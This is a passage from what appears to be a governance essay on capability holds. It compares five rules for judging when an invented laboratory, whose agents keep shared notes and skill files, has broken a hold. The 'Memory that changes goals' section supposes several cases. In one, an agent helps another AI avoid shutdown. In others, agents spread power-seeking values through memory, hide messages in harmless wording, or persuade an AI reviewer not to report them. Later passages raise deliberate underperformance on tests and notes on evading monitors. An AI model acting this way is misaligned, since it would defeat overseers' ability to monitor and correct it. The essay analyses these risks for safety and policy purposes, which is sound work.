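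Human approval is practical for skill files but not for notes, because the laboratory's agents write three or four skill files a day and more than 200 notes. Approval should at least catch some careless code. Shao and colleagues found that agents created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases. But agents could put a rejected procedure into a note instead.

Of these limits, only a ban on general-purpose tools directly targets the by-products of safety research, such as the library that runs experiments in bulk. But that library may be the most valuable thing the agents build for alignment, and it is hard to define a general-purpose tool without including nearly everything they use. The laboratory could instead keep the library and control who may use it and for what.

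Separate stores, approval of shared code and expiry dates seem easy enough to use from the start. Wiping stores or making them read-only is better kept for when a test triggers a review. The laboratory could then stop new entries, return to the last copy that passed and restore the harmless notes one group at a time. A ban on general-purpose tools would make sense only if the laboratory couldn't control their use.

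### Memory that changes goals

Memory might also change what agents try to do, even if it doesn't make them more capable. Herd argues that new beliefs can change how an agent applies its existing values. Suppose an agent has learned in training to be helpful and honest towards people, and later saves the conclusion that AI agents are people too. It might then help another AI avoid shutdown, although its score on research tasks would stay the same. Such conclusions are hard to prevent because agents reach them the same way they reach useful ones.

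According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an agent meant to be helpful, harmless and honest may also notice that these aims conflict and decide that one of them comes first. Without memory, that decision would disappear at the end of the session, but if it were saved in a shared store, every other copy of the agent could read it.

Mallen adds that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread, because an agent that has it has a reason to pass it on to later copies, while an agent without such aims has no similar reason to pass on its indifference. Mallen calls the risk speculative and had seen no clear examples of it. A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* replies that selection among text memories is probably weaker and more benign than selection during training, so if training hasn't produced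 a power-seeking model, notes probably won't either. The commenter concedes that the argument weakens if developers worked hard to prevent such values in training but did nothing about them afterwards.

The evidence is better for changes in narrower habits. Shao and colleagues gave agents records of past cases in which a certain response had earned good feedback. One medical agent, whose records showed reassurance working well, told a patient who had been shot to breathe deeply. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose a response that had worked before but harmed the user or the business. The researchers wrote the records themselves, so the figure doesn't indicate how often such habits would arise in ordinary use. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summaries may also turn a mild preference into a strong one.

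Readable memory makes these changes easier to notice. A reviewer can search for statements such as "AI agents are people" and see which notes agents have started to retrieve unusually often. A reader of the forum series suggests that an agent's choice of what to remember may reveal its values better than its answers do, because that choice is harder to fake.

Reading the notes is not a complete safeguard, because an agent could hide a message in harmless wording, and an AI reviewer might be persuaded by a note not to report it. Mallen therefore suggests a monitor with no access to the shared memories, although it may lack the context to recognize a bad action. A laboratory could use both kinds of reviewer and examine the cases where they disagree.

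The retesting protocol can cover behaviour as well as ability. If the original system refuses 99.4% of harmful requests, about 200 requests are enough to detect a 5-point fall, far fewer than the research tasks require. But a test of that size could easily miss a change that affects only rare situations, and the first sign of such a change might be in the notes.

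## Which changes should count as breaking a hold

If the monthly tests show that the invented laboratory's system has improved by day 180, the laboratory may still have kept its promise, depending on what it promised. A hold could define a breach in at least five ways, and some ordinary changes would count as breaches under one definition but not another.

- Under a weights rule, the laboratory breaches the hold if it changes any weight or adds trained parameters.
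- Under a learning rule, it does so if the system keeps any lasting lesson from its experience, whether in text or in weights.
- Under a ceiling rule, it does so if the whole system, with its harness and store, scores above an agreed level on agreed tasks.
- Under an effort rule, it does so if it spends more than a set amount of computing, time or improvement work without a review.
- Under a risk rule, it does so if assessors estimate that the danger from the system exceeds a limit.

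The weights, learning and effort rules concern what the laboratory does. The ceiling and risk rules concern the result, whoever caused it.

### Any change to the weights

A weights rule is the easiest to check. An inspector computes a hash of the weight files on day 0 and again on day 180. The hash is a short code that changes if even one number in the files changes. Nobody has to judge how capable the system is or read 40,000 notes. The inspector does need access to the running system to confirm that the laboratory is using those files and hasn't attached an adapter.

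This simplicity matters even more between countries that distrust each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that verifying that nobody is creating a new AI is much easier than verifying that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. With 2025 methods, training also needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow network cables could limit a data centre to running models.

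A weights rule ignores accumulated state. In the invented results, the day-180 system did 28 points better on new tasks with familiar software at the lower budget, and the rule would permit all of that improvement. A defender can answer that the rule is only meant to stop learning that people can't read or selectively undo, and that other rules should cover the rest. That answer seems right, but only if the hold includes those other rules.

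A rule against changing weights can also be too strict. The agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues found ways to train deception and sycophancy out of small models, and the rule would stop the laboratory from applying such a method to its own model. A hold could make an exception for approved repairs, with tests before and after.

### Laws that count training compute

The existing laws closest to a weights rule use the amount of computing in a model's training to decide whether it needs extra care, but they don't forbid changing the model. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and providers of such models have extra duties. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this threshold applies to models, not to the systems that contain them, and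 argues that laws of this kind are based on the assumption that progress comes from larger training runs, which already looked doubtful in early 2025.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications toward it. Developers must publish a new report before releasing a substantially modified model, but large developers describe for themselves how they decide what is substantial. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another provider's model takes on a provider's duties if, as a rough test, the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines treat further development by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle.

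The laboratory's store would not affect any of these totals, because writing notes isn't training. Even training on the notes would hardly affect them. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If the 40,000 notes contain 11 million tokens and the laboratory goes through them 100 times, the total is

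6 × 10¹¹ × 1.1 × 10⁹ ≈ 6.6 × 10²⁰ operations.

That is less than a hundred-thousandth of SB 53's threshold. The MIRI draft is far stricter, but it still allows training runs below 10²² operations without approval, about 15 times what this run needs.

If each of the 1,000 copies writes a million tokens a day, training on 180 days of full transcripts takes about 1.1 × 10²³ operations for a single pass. This is slightly over the limit in the MIRI draft, which bans further training of existing models above 10²³ operations. The ban would cover training on the transcripts but not on the notes, even though both may contain much the same lessons.

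### Any lasting learning from experience

A rule that counts any learning as breaking a hold treats changes to notes and changes to weights alike. The argument for it is that test results from day 0 are much more likely to still apply on day 180 if the system has learned nothing in between.

*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) explains why this matters for the law. Many rules assume that the developer settles a model's abilities before release. Lawmakers use training compute to decide which models to regulate, and auditors test models before release. But a model that keeps learning might gradually pick up dangerous abilities in a pharmaceutical company or a university laboratory. It might also lose safeguards its developer installed. Training compute and early audits would then become worse guides to the model's risks. If each user's copy learned separately, there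 would be at least as many models to regulate as users.

Wilf-Townsend writes mainly about models that update their own weights, and allows that such learning might amount to little more than better memory. But the fall in refusals that Shao and colleagues measured suggests that memory alone can undermine earlier tests, so this part of the argument also applies to frozen models. Wilf-Townsend also worries that control would pass from expert developers to users who know far less, which would make it hard to decide who is liable for harm. That matters less during a hold, where the invented laboratory controls its only store and responsibility is clear.

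A rule that counts learning as breaking a hold would forbid most of what the hold is for. Suppose an agent finds on Monday that a method for detecting deception doesn't work, and another agent relies on this finding on Tuesday. The system has learned from experience, so under this rule the laboratory has broken its hold by doing alignment research. If a researcher reads an agent's report and gives better instructions the next morning, an inspector would also have to decide whether the system has learned or only the researcher has.

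Research results often contain methods. If the rule covered only notes that agents write for each other and exempted results that a person has approved, agents could still recover many of their procedures from those results.

The EU AI Act offers a better model for narrowing it. Under Article 43, when a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications and so don't require a new assessment. A laboratory could likewise declare on day 0 which kinds of notes its agents may keep, and only keeping other kinds would count as a breach. This would make the rule workable, but more like permission for certain kinds of learning than a ban on learning.

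### Whether the MIRI draft covers memory

The MIRI treaty is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, but its articles mostly don't cover research on memory and harnesses. They define a training run as a process that optimizes an AI's parameters. Their definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that doesn't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting. The list of restricted research includes better training methods, more efficient chips and approaches to AI other than machine learning, but not better notes or better software for retrieving them.

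The commentary on the articles goes further than the articles themselves. In it, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AIs more capable, including advances in the algorithms for inference (running a trained model). A new memory system for agents could well count as such an advance. The treaty's technical body could also add memory research to the restricted list later. So the draft appears to let agents write notes but leaves open whether anyone may develop better ways for them to do so. A company that relied on the articles alone could reasonably argue that both are legal.

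This gap is less serious in MIRI's plan than it would be in other holds, because MIRI wants to stop early. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing AIs didn't obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through their own work. They added that once an AI can automate a substantial part of AI development, governments must control its use as well as its training. The holds that Carlsmith and the AI Futures Project favour would begin at about that point, so by MIRI's own reasoning a rule about training alone would be inadequate for them.

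### A ceiling on measured capability

Under a ceiling rule, the laboratory may accumulate whatever it likes as long as the whole system stays below the agreed level. It doesn't matter whether a gain comes from weights, notes or a better search function. This is the closest of the five rules to the ordinary meaning of a capability hold.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain work whenever a model fails. Other developers hear about the failure and pause related work too. They all resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

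Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability directly, but they settled for limits on computing because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. This problem is smaller for accumulated state. A training run can produce a large jump in capability before anyone has tested the result, whereas the laboratory's store grows by a little over 200 notes a day. An inspector can usually test the system before it becomes much more capable, although a single good change to the harness might still cause a jump.

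A US bill from September 2026, which has not become law, comes close to a ceiling rule. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of their bill, proposes a ban on any AI system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level capabilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new federal agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at all stages of their life. The bill would also pause "advanced AI development", which the summary doesn't define, until the agency has rules in place.

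The words "can easily be modified" probably extend the ban to a model that reaches human level only with a good store, even while its store is empty. Loading a folder of skill files is about the easiest modification there is. Without those words, a laboratory could pass its test with an empty store and load a backup afterwards.

However, the summary sets a lower ceiling than some holds would. Plan A's final ceiling is "top-expert-dominating AI", which matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. A hold at that level would be illegal under the bill, however well the laboratory controlled its notes.

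Ceiling rules rely on a score that depends on the choice of tasks and the budget, and a system might do badly on purpose. The parties could fix the tasks and the budget before the hold begins, and treat each pass as valid for only a month. That would settle many disputes, but it might not expose a system that hides its ability well. Even with these terms, a laboratory could breach a ceiling without doing anything wrong, for instance if outsiders published a tool that its agents found useful.

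### A limit on effort without review

People who disagree about how to measure capability may still agree to reassess a system after a certain amount of work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a rule like this. The 2023 version called for tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning, tools and similar methods. The October 2024 version required a full reassessment when a model had become notably more capable in tests, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no better way to estimate how much such methods add. Under the 2024 wording, the six-month rule alone would have required about one reassessment of the invented laboratory's system, near the end of the hold.

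The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies sign voluntarily, has a broader set of triggers. Signatories run lighter tests at points that they define by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or "affordances". They also update their safety report when a model's capabilities change materially, and the Code lists further training, additional tools and more inference compute as examples. For their most capable models, they normally update it at least every six months. A memory store that made a model much more capable would fit the duty to update fairly well. It is less clear how the duty applies to a store that a company uses only internally.

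Effort is a poor measure of progress, because agents can work for 180,000 days and produce little of value, or copy one excellent skill file in a second. But passing the limit under this rule only means that the laboratory needs a review. It doesn't imply that the system is dangerous, and the laboratory breaches the hold only if it carries on without the review. A false alarm therefore leads to some extra testing, and a second rule can cover improvements that take little effort.

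A limit in agent-days, unlike one in calendar days, adjusts for the number of copies running. The laboratory's 1,000 copies do 30,000 days of work in a month, but 10,000 copies would do it in three days. The gains between reviews could still be large. If each copy's speed grew by 2% a day, it would rise by 81% in 30 days.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with one that drops its unilateral commitments to pause and relies more on regular public risk reports. Such a report could cover a growing memory store, but Anthropic would not automatically have to stop if the store became too useful.

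Anthropic's chief executive has since announced more specific limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He says the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it also waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

Neither measure limits accumulated state. Smaller-scale research continues during the six weeks, and agents can keep adding to their stores. The 14 days apply to the age of the model, not the age of the notes. A new model could write a skill file on its first day and an older model could use it the next day, unless Anthropic counts writing the file as capability research.

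Amodei doesn't present the delay as a general hold, and he calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible. Lifland's team at the AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The laws Amodei proposes might cover more than the company's own measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This limit might cover agents that rewrite their own harness, depending on whether the law defines self-improvement as requiring a change in weights.

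### A limit on estimated risk

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, calls a limit on existential risk its best guess at the ideal regime. Several outside organizations would have the same access to a company as its employees do, and each would estimate the existential risk from the company's operations over a coming period. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay within the limit, perhaps 1% a month.

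The 1% comes from an example. The project supposes that development at full speed carries a 75% chance of AI takeover, which the regime might reduce to around 40% while the US stays ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, and the risks were independent, the total would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%.

The project concedes that this is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

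A risk rule is the only one of the five that gives a laboratory credit for making its system safer. After six months of alignment research, the store may contain better monitors and ways to detect deception, so the system might be more capable but less dangerous at day 180 than at day 0. The rule also covers changes that could raise the danger without raising any test score, such as a note that explains how to avoid the laboratory's monitors.

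The weakness is that nobody knows how to measure such risks accurately. Suppose three assessors estimate the laboratory's monthly risk at 0.3%, 0.9% and 3%. The laboratory has breached a 1% limit if we use the average, 1.4%, but not if we use the median, 0.9%. The AI Futures Project also expects companies to put pressure on the assessors, and says a government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a limit on computing.

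These are strong reasons not to rely on a risk rule alone. A partial remedy is to let a high risk estimate stop the laboratory but not let a low one excuse breaking other rules. Pressure for low estimates would then have less effect, but the laboratory would also get much less credit for making its system safer, which was the rule's main attraction.

SB 53 already gives large developers a way to report such estimates. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. An assessment could include the effect of accumulated notes, but the law doesn't set a level of risk at which the developer must stop.

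### The AI Futures Project's options for slowing down

The project's post presents the risk limit as one of several tentative options. The project would start with the simplest option and move on to ones that work better but take more preparation.

| Option | What companies must do | Would a growing memory store count? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Spend all computing on outside customers | Not directly, but the company's own agents would have to stop |
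| Compute shares | Spend at least 70% on customers and 25% on published safety research | No, though outsiders could see much of it |
| Minimum age | Use only models at least nine months old for AI research | No |
| Capability index | Keep models used for AI research below a set score | Only if evaluators test them with the store |
| Risk limit | Stay below a set risk, such as 1% a month | Yes, if assessors examine it |

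The simplest form of the pause would end all of the invented laboratory's work, because all 1,000 copies serve the laboratory itself. Customers' agents could still accumulate notes. The project regards the pause as a stopgap and acknowledges that people would go on making models cheaper to run.

The compute shares are more interesting for a hold. The project doubts that regulators could reliably tell safety research from capability research, since most research projects mix the two. It therefore suggests that companies publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that secretly used this share to improve its models would pay the full cost and then have to share the benefits with its competitors.

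If the laboratory's agents ran on this share, most of their skill files and code would presumably become public. Inspectors, journalists and rivals could watch the store grow and also use it, so the rule would spread the gains to everybody. The project's modelling allows for such spillover. The proposal leaves 5% of computing for capability research, and the project assumes that the published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% would.

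The minimum age, by contrast, is meant to keep the newest models away from AI research, which lengthens the transition and delays when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor. A model that finished training on day 0 would be only six months old on day 180, so it couldn't do AI research during the hold unless the rule made an exception for safety work. The project would like such exceptions but would give them up if companies exploited them. After nine months, the model could start work with any notes it was given, including notes from a much newer model.

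For the capability index, the project suggests some private tests and something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It expects evaluators to catch deliberate underperformance, for instance by fine-tuning models on AI research tasks. A hold with a weights rule would have to exempt this fine-tuning. It would also have to require evaluators to test the agent as the laboratory uses it, because an index of bare models would give the same score on day 0 and day 180.

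### Six cases

The table applies the five rules to possible changes in the invented laboratory. It assumes that the ceiling is slightly above the day-0 system's score, that the laboratory needs a review after every 30,000 agent-days, and that the risk limit is 1% a month. "Yes" means the change is a breach.

| Change | Weights | Learning | Ceiling | Effort | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over a fixed set of papers | No | No | Possibly | No | Unlikely |
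| Notes on one codebase | No | Yes | Unlikely | Only without a review | Unlikely |
| A general proof library | No | Yes | Possibly | Only without a review | Unlikely |
| A skill file from a stronger model | No | No | Possibly | No | Possibly |
| A trained adapter | Yes | Usually | Possibly | Only without a review | Possibly |
| Better public software from outsiders | No | No | Possibly | No | Possibly |

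Searching a fixed set of papers is retrieval without learning, since the agents add nothing to the set. It would breach a weights rule only if the laboratory trained a new search network for it during the hold. Searching could still improve the agents' results substantially. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents seemed to do worse when they did not survey earlier research, although that result is uncertain.

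Notes on one codebase mostly contain facts specific to it. They make agents faster at one job but help little elsewhere, so they would raise a ceiling score only if the tests used the same codebase. The learning rule forbids such notes anyway.

A proof library is a harder case, because agents can reuse its theorems in many projects. It might push the system over a ceiling in mathematics while hardly making it more dangerous. Building one can also take little effort. If the "dozens of agents" in the Fermat project were 50 agents, 11 days of their work would be 550 agent-days. That is less than 2% of what the invented laboratory is allowed to do between reviews, so under an effort rule with a limit that high, agents could build an entire library before anyone had to look at it.

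None of the weights, learning and effort rules covers the skill file from a stronger model, because the laboratory hasn't changed a weight, its system has learned nothing from its own experience, and copying the file takes a moment. Yet in the spreadsheet tests by Lan and colleagues, a skill file that GPT-5.4 had helped adapt roughly tripled GPT-4.1-mini's success rate. That method also used the weaker model's own attempts, so a learning rule might cover it, but such a rule would not cover an ordinary downloaded file.

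A trained adapter breaks a rule against changing weights even if it only makes the agents' reports easier to read. It breaks a rule against learning if the laboratory trained it on the agents' experience, but perhaps not if the laboratory used a textbook. Assessors might rate an adapter as riskier than a text file with the same effect on test scores, because they can't read what the adapter has learned.

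When public software improves, the laboratory only installs an update. Suppose outsiders release a library that runs experiments in bulk, much like the one an agent built on day 70. Both libraries could produce the same gain, but the learning rule would forbid only the agent's version.

### Where the rules disagree

The learning rule does poorly in this comparison because it forbids notes on one codebase, which are nearly harmless, but permits a skill file from a stronger model, which may be more harmful. Broadening the rule to ban imported procedures would also ban textbooks and software manuals. The rule would suit a short hold meant only to keep a system exactly as evaluators had tested it, but not a hold that exists so that agents can do research.

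The weights rule and the ceiling rule can give different results because they serve different purposes. The weights rule is meant to preserve the system that people have tested and partly understand, so an adapter is a problem even if it adds no capability. The ceiling rule is meant to limit what the system can do, so an adapter matters only if the score rises. Most holds have both aims, so neither rule can replace the other.

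It seems unfair to punish a laboratory for a public tool that strangers wrote, but the system is just as dangerous whoever wrote it. The laboratory could freeze all its software on day 0, but it would then miss security fixes. A better solution is to give the laboratory perhaps 14 days after a test shows that the system is above the ceiling to bring it back down, by removing the new tool or returning to the last store that passed. The laboratory would breach the hold only if it failed to do so or hid the result. It should still stop the most dangerous work immediately, since a system can do harm in less than 14 days.

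The best choice also depends on who needs convincing. A company that wants to keep its own promise can use a ceiling rule, because it can give inspectors its memory store, harness and test results. Two rival governments may refuse each other that access, since a good memory store is a valuable secret. They may have to rely mainly on limits on weights and computing, which inspectors can check without reading the store, and accept that the systems will improve somewhat during the hold. They could allow for this by starting the hold at a lower capability level.

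For a laboratory that does grant access, a combination of rules is probably most sensible. Changing the weights without the inspector's approval, including through continual learning, would be a breach. So would passing the effort limit without a review, or leaving the system above the ceiling after the deadline. A high risk estimate could stop the work early. Retrieval, memory and continual learning in text would not be breaches in themselves.

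A fixed ceiling becomes harder to comply with as a hold gets longer. In a 180-day hold, a laboratory may need to give up only a tool or two to stay below the ceiling. But over ten years, outsiders could improve public software so much that the laboratory could stay below it only by using badly outdated tools. The parties would then have to raise the ceiling or restrict what everyone else may build.
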